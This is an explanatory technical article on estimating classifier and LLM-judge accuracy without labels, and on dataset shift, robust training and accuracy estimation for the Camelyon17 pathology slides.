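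The problem can't be detected from the votes, because if the two classes are equally common, three independent classifiers with accuracies of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.80 would produce the same combinations of votes at the same rates.

Dataset shift can cause this kind of dependence even if the classifiers have nothing else in common. Suppose half the photographs are clear and half are foggy, and each of three classifiers gets 95% of the clear ones and 55% of the foggy ones right. Their errors are independent within each half. Across all the photographs, though, one that a classifier gets wrong is more likely to be foggy, so the other classifiers are more likely to get it wrong too. Any two classifiers agree on 70.5% of the photographs, from which the formula gives an accuracy of 82%, but each classifier's true accuracy is 75%.

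One remedy is to also estimate the difficulty of each item. GLAD, a method described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), gives each annotator an ability α and each item an ease β, and sets the probability of a correct label to 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)). An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when β is 0.1. GLAD accounts for items that are hard for everyone, but not for mistakes that only some annotators share.

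### Dawid and Skene's method for unequal error rates

The agreement formula also fails if accuracy differs between the classes. Suppose three classifiers with independent errors each get 90% of class A and 50% of class B right, and the classes are equally common. Each classifier's accuracy is 70%, but each pair agrees on 66% of inputs, so the formula gives an accuracy estimate of 78%.

Dawid and Skene's model avoids this by giving each observer a separate set of error rates for every true class. The EM algorithm estimates these rates by alternating between two calculations:

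1. Start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Count how often each observer gives each answer to inputs of each class, and how common each class is.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of every possible true label for each input, by multiplying the frequency of the class by the probability of each observer's answer given that class.
4. Repeat the count with these probabilities as weights, and continue until the rates stop changing.

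For example, suppose the current rates for three observers are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on each of two equally common classes, A and B. The first observer answers A and the other two answer B. The probabilities of A and B are then proportional to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The case therefore counts as 49% A and 51% B, whereas a majority vote would count it entirely as B.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that the algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", can settle on a solution that is not the best one. It also shows that with two classes, three informative annotators are enough if their errors are independent and something rules out the mirror solution.

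*BayesPath* (2026) still uses the method. It has a model name the organ in a tissue slide from several views, and treats the answers as repeated votes by one annotator. Without labels, the algorithm found the model's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle. Repeated votes by one model are unlikely to be independent, but *BayesPath* scales them down so that all the views of a slide together count as one vote.

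### Algebraic evaluation

Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, solves the two-class problem directly, without repeated guesses. Three classifiers can produce eight voting patterns, and each pattern has an equation. For the pattern A, B, A it is

f(A, B, A) = P_A p₁A (1 − p₂A) p₃A + P_B (1 − p₁B) p₂B (1 − p₃B)

Here f is the share of inputs with that pattern, P_A and P_B are the shares of the two classes, and p₁A is classifier 1's accuracy on class A. The first term is the share of inputs that have the pattern and are really A, so classifier 2 is wrong. The second is the share that have the pattern and are really B, so classifiers 1 and 3 are wrong. The eight pattern shares add up to 1, so seven of the equations are independent, and there are seven unknowns: one class share and six accuracies.

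Corrada-Emmanuel proves that there are exactly two solutions when the classifiers' errors are independent, and one of them is true. The other swaps the class shares and replaces each classifier's accuracy on class A with 1 minus its accuracy on class B. Users can choose the solution with the higher total accuracy or the one that matches what they know about the class frequencies. In US tax records, for example, high incomes are the rarer class.

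The 2024 paper tested the method on census records, using small neural networks that predicted whether a person had a job. In one batch of 20,000 records, 10% of the people had no job. The published vote counts give these results:

| | True value | Algebraic evaluation | Majority vote taken as truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of classifier 1 | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy of classifier 2 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 78.7% |
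| Accuracy of classifier 3 | 70.9% | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| Share without a job | 10.0% | 8.9% | 17.9% |

The algebraic estimates of overall accuracy are within one percentage point of the true values. The estimates for the rare class are less exact. Classifier 3 correctly classified 69% of the people without a job, but the estimate was 75%.

Corrada-Emmanuel's stated aim in building these classifiers was independence, not accuracy. Each one used three census columns that no other classifier used and trained on different records. Corrada-Emmanuel chose how to divide the columns by searching through about 100 random splits. A developer who wanted the best possible classifiers would let each one use more of the columns, and their errors would probably be more strongly correlated.

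### Impossible values and blind spots

When errors are dependent, the equations sometimes give an impossible answer. For example, the simpler agreement formula gives classifier 1 an accuracy of 103% when the agreement rates are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.75, and it requires the square root of a negative number when they are 0.74, 0.66 and 0.45. Either result means that the assumptions are false or, in a small batch, that chance has distorted the agreement rates. Treating the majority vote as the truth never gives such a warning, because its estimates always lie between 0% and 100%.

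Corrada-Emmanuel adds a stricter test. The share of a class in a finite batch is a ratio of whole numbers, so an irrational estimate proves that the errors in that batch were not exactly independent. The test has little practical use because all the census experiments gave irrational estimates, although their classifiers were nearly independent. Also, a rational estimate doesn't prove independence.

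The warnings also miss many harmful cases, such as the example above, where the estimates of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.80 look reasonable. In the 2023 experiments, Corrada-Emmanuel discarded groups of classifiers that gave impossible values, then those whose estimates failed a further consistency check. The remaining estimates were sometimes within 1% of the truth, but even slightly correlated errors remained a problem.

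Small correlations distort the accuracy estimates most near what Corrada-Emmanuel calls blind spots, where a classifier's accuracy on a class equals the share of all inputs it assigns to that class. For example, a classifier that answers A for 70% of true A's and 70% of true B's is at a blind spot, because its answers carry no information about the class.

The agreement formula has the same weakness. In the earlier example, with classifiers of accuracy 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, if shared mistakes raise the agreement between the second and third by one percentage point, the estimate for the first falls from 90% to 88%. If the third classifier were only 52% accurate, the same change would lower the estimate from 90% to 80%. Chance alone can cause a change of that size, since an agreement rate measured on 1,000 inputs typically varies by about 1.5 points.

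### No-knowledge alarms

Corrada-Emmanuel's later work drops the independence assumption and produces a weaker result, a list of every evaluation that is logically consistent with the observed answers. For example, if two graders disagree about an item, they cannot both be perfect.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of one classifier and ten items. Before anyone sees its answers, there are 286 possible combinations of the number of true A's, the number of true A's it gets right and the number of true B's it gets right. If it answers A four times and B six times, zero to four of its A answers and zero to six of its B answers can be right, which leaves 5 × 7 = 35 combinations.

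An alarm starts with a standard, such as "every grader is at least 70% accurate on every label". For every possible set of true label counts, a program checks whether all the graders could meet the standard. If no set allows this, at least one grader must fall short.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applied this to 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark for language models that grade other models. The two graders were GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators. One grader preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. The other preferred the first answer 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties.

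The paper states that these counts rule out both graders being at least 50% accurate on every label, and the other 2025 paper puts the limit at about 46%. Both figures are too low. Suppose the true counts were 6, 15 and 4. The grader whose counts were 5, 10 and 10 could be right on 5 of 6, 10 of 15 and 4 of 4. The other grader could be right on 4 of 6, 15 of 15 and 3 of 4. Both would be at least two-thirds accurate on every label.

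The proof works for any standard above two-thirds. Under such a standard, four "first" answers allow at most 5 true firsts, ten "second" answers allow at most 14 true seconds, and three ties allow at most 4 true ties. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 pairs, so an alarm set at 70% would go off. The alarm would be correct because, judged by the majority of human experts, one grader was right on only 1 of 7 ties, and the other on only 1 of the 4 pairs in which the first answer was better.

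A correctly calculated alarm of this kind never goes off without cause, provided that the items have true answers. Some may not, since human graders in MT-Bench agree with each other only about 80% of the time. The alarm also can't identify which grader is at fault. More seriously, it can't detect mistakes that all the graders share. If they give identical answers, those answers could all be correct, so the alarm doesn't go off, whatever standard of accuracy is set.

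### Do language models make independent errors?

Developers increasingly use panels of language models as judges, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 human annotators counted as correct.

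To measure dependence, Kohli calculated the average correlation φ between the judges' errors and converted it to a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. With independent errors, the panel's majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

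This much dependence would make an accuracy estimate much too high. The judges averaged about 68% accuracy. If three two-class classifiers had that accuracy and the same error correlation, each pair would agree on 73.5% of inputs, and the agreement formula would put their accuracy at 84%.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items, but ambiguity is not the main explanation. On the 179 items with at least 80% human agreement, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses when the correct choice was known, it had 1.99. The errors also remained dependent within each true label, which violates Dawid and Skene's assumption.

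Choosing models from different companies did not prevent shared errors. The two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also reduced the number, to 1.94. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on such tasks, so people also share mistakes, but fewer than the models do.

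Dawid and Skene's algorithm did not help much either. The labels it inferred for the sentence pairs were 70.7% accurate, slightly worse than the majority vote. On one other dataset, it improved accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%.

A larger panel has the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on three sets of language tasks and found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes by the same measure. Another panel of 32, used on comments that people had rated for toxicity, had 1.68. The number depends on the panel's purpose, and for reproducing the full spread of human answers, the panels for the three language tasks were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels per item.

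Selecting judges worked better than adding them. The team started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. But the selection used human labels, which aren't available when estimating accuracy without labels.

### Modeling the dependence

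If judges share mistakes, a natural reply is to include the sharing in the model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a formula from the physics of magnets. For votes J₁, J₂ and so on, each 0 or 1, the probability of a voting pattern given the true class is proportional to

exp( Σⱼ hⱼ Jⱼ + Σ_{j<k} Wⱼₖ Jⱼ Jₖ )

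The parameter hⱼ controls judge j's tendency to vote 1, and the coupling Wⱼₖ makes judges j and k more or less likely to vote 1 together. If two judges both have h = 0 and their coupling is W = 1.1, each votes 1 two-thirds of the time. Independent judges with that rate would both vote 1 in 44% of cases, but these two do so in 50%. If all couplings are zero, the judges are independent.

If the couplings are the same for both classes, the best way to infer the true label is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence. If they differ between classes, the strength of the agreement is itself evidence about the class.

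In one theoretical case, every judge is better than chance, but nearly all the judges lean the wrong way on some positive items. If half the items are positive and this happens on a fifth of the positive ones, a method that assumes independence gets 10% of all items wrong, however many judges there are. The correct model's error approaches zero as judges are added, because the judges agree more strongly on positive items than on negative ones, whether they lean the right way or the wrong way.

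The team also tested six language models on real tasks. With class-dependent couplings, the inferred labels were 90% accurate on whether a text was relevant to a question, 79% on whether a comment was toxic and 68% on whether a summary was correct. A weighted vote that assumed independent errors reached 82%, 72% and 61%. These gains are larger than those Kohli got from reweighting votes, but Kohli used other tasks and did not test Ising models.

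The improvement requires more judges and more data. With three judges, the class-dependent model has 13 unknowns (six h's, six couplings and a class share), but the voting patterns provide only seven independent frequencies. With fewer than five judges, the unknowns outnumber the frequencies. The team used six judges and 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled items per task for the results above. They fit the model by approximation and have not proved that the fit converges on the right answer.

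The model also replaces the independence assumption with the assumption that couplings between pairs of judges describe all the dependence. The experiments measured the accuracy of the inferred labels, but not how well the method estimates each judge's accuracy.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking the model on a small labeled set. Even a few hundred labels can reveal a large error. In the example with shared mistakes, the agreement formula gave an accuracy of 87% for the second classifier, but its true accuracy was 80%. Labeling 400 inputs would give an estimate within about four points of the true accuracy, which is usually enough to distinguish 80% from 87%.

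## Hospital slides from Camelyon17 as a test of both approaches

Researchers have tested both approaches to dataset shift on Camelyon17, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The dataset consists of microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) turned 50 of these slides into a classification task for *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts.

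The slides are cut into about 450,000 patches of 96 by 96 pixels. The classifier has to decide whether the central 32 by 32 pixels of each patch contain any tumor tissue. The labels come from outlines drawn by pathologists. Laboratories stain tissue to make the cells visible, and the resulting colors differ between hospitals, as do the scanners and the patients. Earlier work identified staining as the main source of variation in this dataset.

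The training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals. A fourth hospital provides 34,904 patches for choosing settings, and a fifth provides 85,054 for testing. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most different. Half the patches in each set contain tumor, so a loss of accuracy can't come from a change in class frequencies.

An ordinary network correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% of patches from the fourth hospital and 70.3% from the fifth, the test hospital. These are averages over ten training runs that differed only in random seed. Accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, and a run's accuracy at the fourth hospital did not reliably predict its accuracy at the fifth.

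When the team moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the hospital's tissue is not impossibly hard to classify.

### Training for the worst hospital

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, so a network can do badly on a small group without much effect on the total. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead:

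min over θ of max over g of [ average of L(θ, x, y) over group g ]

On Camelyon17, each training hospital is a group. If their average losses are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, training concentrates on the third hospital until its loss is no longer the highest. If a model's true average loss is at most 0.4 at each hospital, it is also at most 0.4 on any mixture of the three. This bound does not apply to another hospital whose slides have different colors.

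A large network can also fit every training example almost perfectly, which leaves all the group losses near zero, so the method has no high-loss group to focus on. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found this with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs they grouped by hair color and sex. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. Ordinary training and group DRO both reached about 95% average accuracy but only 41.1% on the worst group. When a strong penalty on large weights prevented a perfect fit, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training.

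### Looking for features that work the same way everywhere

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that worst-case training cannot remove misleading correlations. They show that, under fairly mild conditions, its solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training losses. If color helps predict tumors at all three training hospitals, using color lowers every such average.

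Their alternative makes use of differences between the training environments. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies, which suggests that it is unreliable, while the shape of a cow stays the same. Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, looks for features Φ on which the same final classifier w is the best possible one in every environment e:

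min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w also minimizes each Rₑ on its own

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. This problem is very hard to solve directly, so the practical version adds a penalty to ordinary training:

Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ [ slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1 ]² }

In this version, Φ is the whole model and w is a number that multiplies its output. If a slightly larger or smaller w would lower the loss in some environment, the model is not optimal there and the slope is not zero.

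For example, suppose a rule based on color is right on 90% of patches at one hospital and 80% at another, while a rule based on cell shape is right on 85% at both. Both rules give every answer 85% confidence. Each rule's losses at the two hospitals add up to 0.85, so ordinary training doesn't favor the shape rule. But the color rule is underconfident at the first hospital and overconfident at the second. Its slopes are −0.087 and 0.087, which gives a penalty of 0.015λ, while the shape rule's penalty is zero. At a third hospital where color had no relation to tumors, the color rule would be right half the time and the shape rule, if it still worked, 85% of the time.

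If the color rule were right on 91% and 81% of patches, and made each prediction with 86% confidence, the penalty's weight λ would have to exceed about 2 for training to select the shape rule. For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues tuned λ on the fourth hospital and selected 1, the lowest value they tried. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), the main theorem behind IRM covers linear models, and only under certain conditions on the data and the training environments.

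### Ordinary training is hard to beat

Koh and colleagues also tested CORAL, which penalizes differences between hospitals in the means and covariances of the network's features. Accuracy on Camelyon17 was:

| Training | Held-out patches, training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
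| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% |

None of the three methods improved on ordinary training at the test hospital. These averages are each uncertain by two to three points because results varied between runs, so group DRO may be as good as ordinary training, but CORAL was clearly worse. Accuracy at the fourth hospital was a poor guide to accuracy at the test hospital, since a developer who picked the method that scored highest at the fourth would have chosen IRM or CORAL.

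This result fits a larger comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used their DomainBed test suite to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets, not including Camelyon17. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in all. Average accuracy was 67.0% for ordinary training, 67.2% for CORAL, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group DRO. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however they chose the settings. They suspect ordinary training looked weak in earlier work partly because it was run with smaller networks, less augmentation and less careful tuning.

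IRM did much better on digits with misleading colors, but only when the researchers chose the settings with labeled images from the test domain. It then scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. When they chose the settings with data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8%, about the same as ordinary training. IRM can work on a problem that suits it, but finding the right settings took labels that a user would not normally have.

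*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that added penalties hurt because they make the network fit its training data worse. This probably doesn't explain CORAL's result on Camelyon17, because CORAL had the highest accuracy of all the methods on held-out patches from the training hospitals.

Group DRO did help on another WILDS dataset, where the task is to detect toxic online comments. It raised the lowest accuracy for any demographic group from 56.0% to 70.0%. All the groups in that test also appear in the training data, which is the situation group DRO is designed for.

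### Randomizing the stain color

A much simpler method works well on Camelyon17 because it targets the known cause of the shift. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) used stain color jitter, which randomly varies the colors of the two standard dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, in each training patch without changing the shapes of the cells. Their accuracy at the test hospital rose from 65.2% with ordinary training to 90.5% with stain color jitter. RandAugment, a standard set of random image operations, reached 75.3%, and IRM reached 62.4%.

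Gao and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of features that vary between hospitals. Stain color is unrelated to cancer, but with only three training hospitals it happens to correlate with the labels. Features related to cancer stage help to recognize tumors at any hospital, but they vary too, because most patients at two of the hospitals had early-stage cancer while nearly half of those at the third had a later stage. A method that removes every difference between hospitals therefore removes useful features along with stain color. Color jitter removes only the stain color differences and keeps the features related to cancer stage.

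They analyzed this in a linear model in which each hospital has its own values of the useful and the misleading features. If there are fewer hospitals than such features, a model can learn which values happened to occur together and use the misleading features in place of the useful ones. Adding hospitals solves this problem, but adding patches from the same hospitals does not. Randomizing only the misleading features greatly reduces the number of hospitals needed. Randomizing all the features that vary between hospitals leaves an error that adding hospitals does not reduce.

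Large-scale pretraining helped even more. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on slides from the three training hospitals, and it reached 96.0% at the test hospital without color jitter and 97.1% with it. The network was much larger than the usual ones, so pretraining alone does not explain the gain. A model pretrained on tissue slides might do even better, but its developers would have to check that its training data did not include the public Camelyon slides.

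Color jitter worked because people already knew that staining was the problem, but knowing the problem does not always help as much. For wildlife cameras, Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from other cameras that had photographed the same species. The F1 score at new cameras, averaged over species, rose from 30.2% to 36.5%, still far below the 50.2% at cameras from the training data.

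### Ten estimators on the same slides

Estimating accuracy on Camelyon17 without labels is difficult too. *ODP-Bench*, published in October 2025, tested ten estimators on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models, 90 of them for Camelyon17. Only a few of the estimators produce an accuracy in percent, so the benchmark measures how well each one ranks the models, using Spearman's rank correlation:

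ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's rank by estimate and its rank by true accuracy. ρ is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when they are exactly reversed. The table shows four of the datasets. The CelebA test images are all of blond men.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNetV2 | Camelyon17 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.951 | 0.993 | 0.296 | 0.392 |
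| Agreement-on-the-line | 0.991 | 0.996 | −0.637 | 0.162 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.884 | 0.958 | −0.506 | 0.369 |
| Neighborhood invariance | 0.818 | 0.845 | −0.513 | 0.027 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.934 | 0.260 | 0.632 | 0.498 |
| MaNo | 0.836 | 0.149 | 0.056 | 0.463 |
| Dispersion score | 0.903 | 0.323 | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Meta-distribution energy | −0.832 | −0.216 | 0.315 | −0.350 |
| COT | 0.980 | 0.357 | 0.796 | −0.922 |
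| COT with a threshold | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.668 | −0.825 |

The dispersion score measures how far apart the features of the predicted classes lie, and meta-distribution energy is computed from the network's raw outputs. Agreement-on-the-line was the best estimator on CIFAR-10-C and the worst on Camelyon17. Someone who used it to choose among the Camelyon17 models would tend to pick a bad one. The method assumes a linear relation between source and target accuracy, and Miller and colleagues had already found no clear one on these slides.

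### A good ranking can come with large errors

Rank correlation ignores the size of the errors. Suppose three models have true accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and an estimator gives 90%, 92% and 94%. The rank correlation is 1, but the estimates are off by 22 points on average. If the true accuracies are instead 70%, 71% and 72% and the estimates are 72%, 71% and 70%, the rank correlation is −1, but the average error is 1.3 points.

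On tissue slides from a new hospital, the refined agreement method of Baek and colleagues had less than half of ATC's average error, although ATC has the better rank correlation in the table. The two studies used different models, so this is not a strict comparison. Still, a rank correlation of −0.637 does not prove that agreement gives worse accuracy estimates than ATC.

A poor overall ranking can also be good enough for choosing a model. On ImageNet-A, MaNo put most models in the wrong order, but 82% of those it placed in the top tenth belonged there.

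### Why misleading features also mislead the estimators

Most estimators treat confident or stable predictions as likely to be right, but a network that relies on a misleading feature can be confident, stable and wrong. In the CelebA training data, blond hair is far more common among women, and ordinary networks confidently classify blond men as not blond. ATC counts many of these errors as correct. Two networks that rely on the same misleading feature agree with each other, and neighborhood invariance is also high because small alterations to the photograph do not change the man's sex. Heavier reliance on the misleading feature can therefore raise a network's estimated accuracy.

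*ODP-Bench* checks this explanation by ranking models on one object category at a time from PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These subsets also contain only one class, but they have no strong misleading correlation. The five estimators that can handle a single class had average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, so testing on a subgroup is not enough by itself to make them fail.

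Stain color may play the same role on Camelyon17. If several networks all mistake an unfamiliar shade for a sign of tumor, they will agree on wrong answers and be confident in them. This would explain the negative correlations for agreement and difference of confidences, although the benchmark did not test this directly.

COT's results depend instead on its assumption that class frequencies stay the same. This holds on Camelyon17, where every part has equal numbers of tumor and healthy patches. If a network labels 80% of all patches as tumor when only half contain it, it must be wrong on at least 30%, and COT can use this fact without any labels. The assumption fails badly on the CelebA test set, which contains only blond people, so COT gives lower accuracy estimates to networks that correctly classify more of them as blond. Real slides usually have far more healthy patches than tumor patches,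 in proportions that vary, so COT's good result on Camelyon17 may not carry over to hospital use.

Each estimator therefore relies on a regularity that some shifts preserve and others break, as expected from the impossibility result of Garg and colleagues. By the benchmark's standard of a correlation above 0.7, agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and COT on seven. Camelyon17 was one of COT's seven, but nobody could have known that without labels.

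Robust training may make estimation slightly easier. On PACS, the average correlation over the ten estimators was 0.553 for networks with ordinary training and 0.569 to 0.620 for networks trained with four methods meant to withstand shift. These differences are small and come from one dataset.

### Labeling a random sample

The alternative is to draw a random sample of the target data, label it and count the errors. For a sample of n items and a true accuracy a, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

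1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

The margin is largest when a is 50%. Keeping it within 5 points at that accuracy requires n to be at least 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2, or 385 labels. If a is 70%, 323 labels are enough. Keeping the margin within 2 points requires 2,401 labels when a is 50%.

This calculation is valid however the target differs from the source, whether by covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or a mixture, because the labels come from the target itself. It requires a random sample, correct labels and a target that stays the same. If the hospital replaces its scanner or changes its staining, it needs a new sample.

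On difficult shifts, a small number of labels is enough to beat the estimators. If a classifier's accuracy is 70%, estimating it from about 45 randomly chosen labeled patches gives an average error of 5.5 points, the same as the agreement method of Baek and colleagues on tissue slides. About ten labeled patches are enough to match ATC's average error of 11.9 points. Where an estimator works well, it can replace many more labels. Matching the average error of 0.75 points that Liu and colleagues measured for ATC on ImageNetV2 would take roughly 2,500 labels.

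All 85,054 test patches come from ten slides, and patches from one slide share the same staining and come from the same patient. A random sample of 385 patches therefore gives a good estimate for those ten slides, but not necessarily for the hospital's next patients. If the errors on two patches from the same slide have a correlation of 0.1, then 385 patches spread over ten slides provide only as much information as about 81 independent patches, and the margin of error for the hospital as a whole grows from 5 points to 11. Labeling one patch from each of 385 slides would be better.

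Labels can also improve the classifier. Koh and colleagues moved one slide, containing about 6% of the test patches (roughly 5,000), into the training set, which raised accuracy on the other slides by 12 points. An accuracy estimate needs far fewer labels, but a pathologist can produce this many by outlining the tumors on one slide. The hospital should use separate labels for training and testing, or the accuracy estimate will probably be too high.

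### Prediction sets from a few target labels

With a few target labels, conformal prediction can also replace the classifier's single answer with a set of possible labels and guarantee how often the set contains the true one. In a simple version, each labeled target patch gets a score equal to 1 minus the network's probability for the correct label. With 99 labeled patches and a goal of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new patch includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A patch with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 gets one label, and a patch with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both.

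The true label is then in the set at least 90% of the time on average, however far the target is from the source, provided that the new patches come from the same distribution as the 99. But the average can hide poor results on difficult cases, because the sets might contain the right label for every ordinary patch and omit it for every unusual one.

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, try to spread the errors more evenly. They use some of the target labels to train a second model, which predicts whether the original classifier is right on a given input. If the classifier predicts "tumor" and the second model gives it a 60% chance of being right, the method uses probabilities of 60% for tumor and 40% for healthy tissue. They use the remaining labels to set the threshold. The average guarantee holds even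 if the second model is poor, although the sets may then be larger or less reliable on difficult cases. Another version also guarantees coverage separately for inputs where the second model rates the classifier's prediction as reliable and those where it rates the prediction as unreliable.

A network that is right on only 70% of patches can still have 90% coverage if it returns both labels often enough, so this guarantee does not estimate accuracy. With only two classes, a set with both labels gives no information about the patch, so a pathologist would have to examine it.
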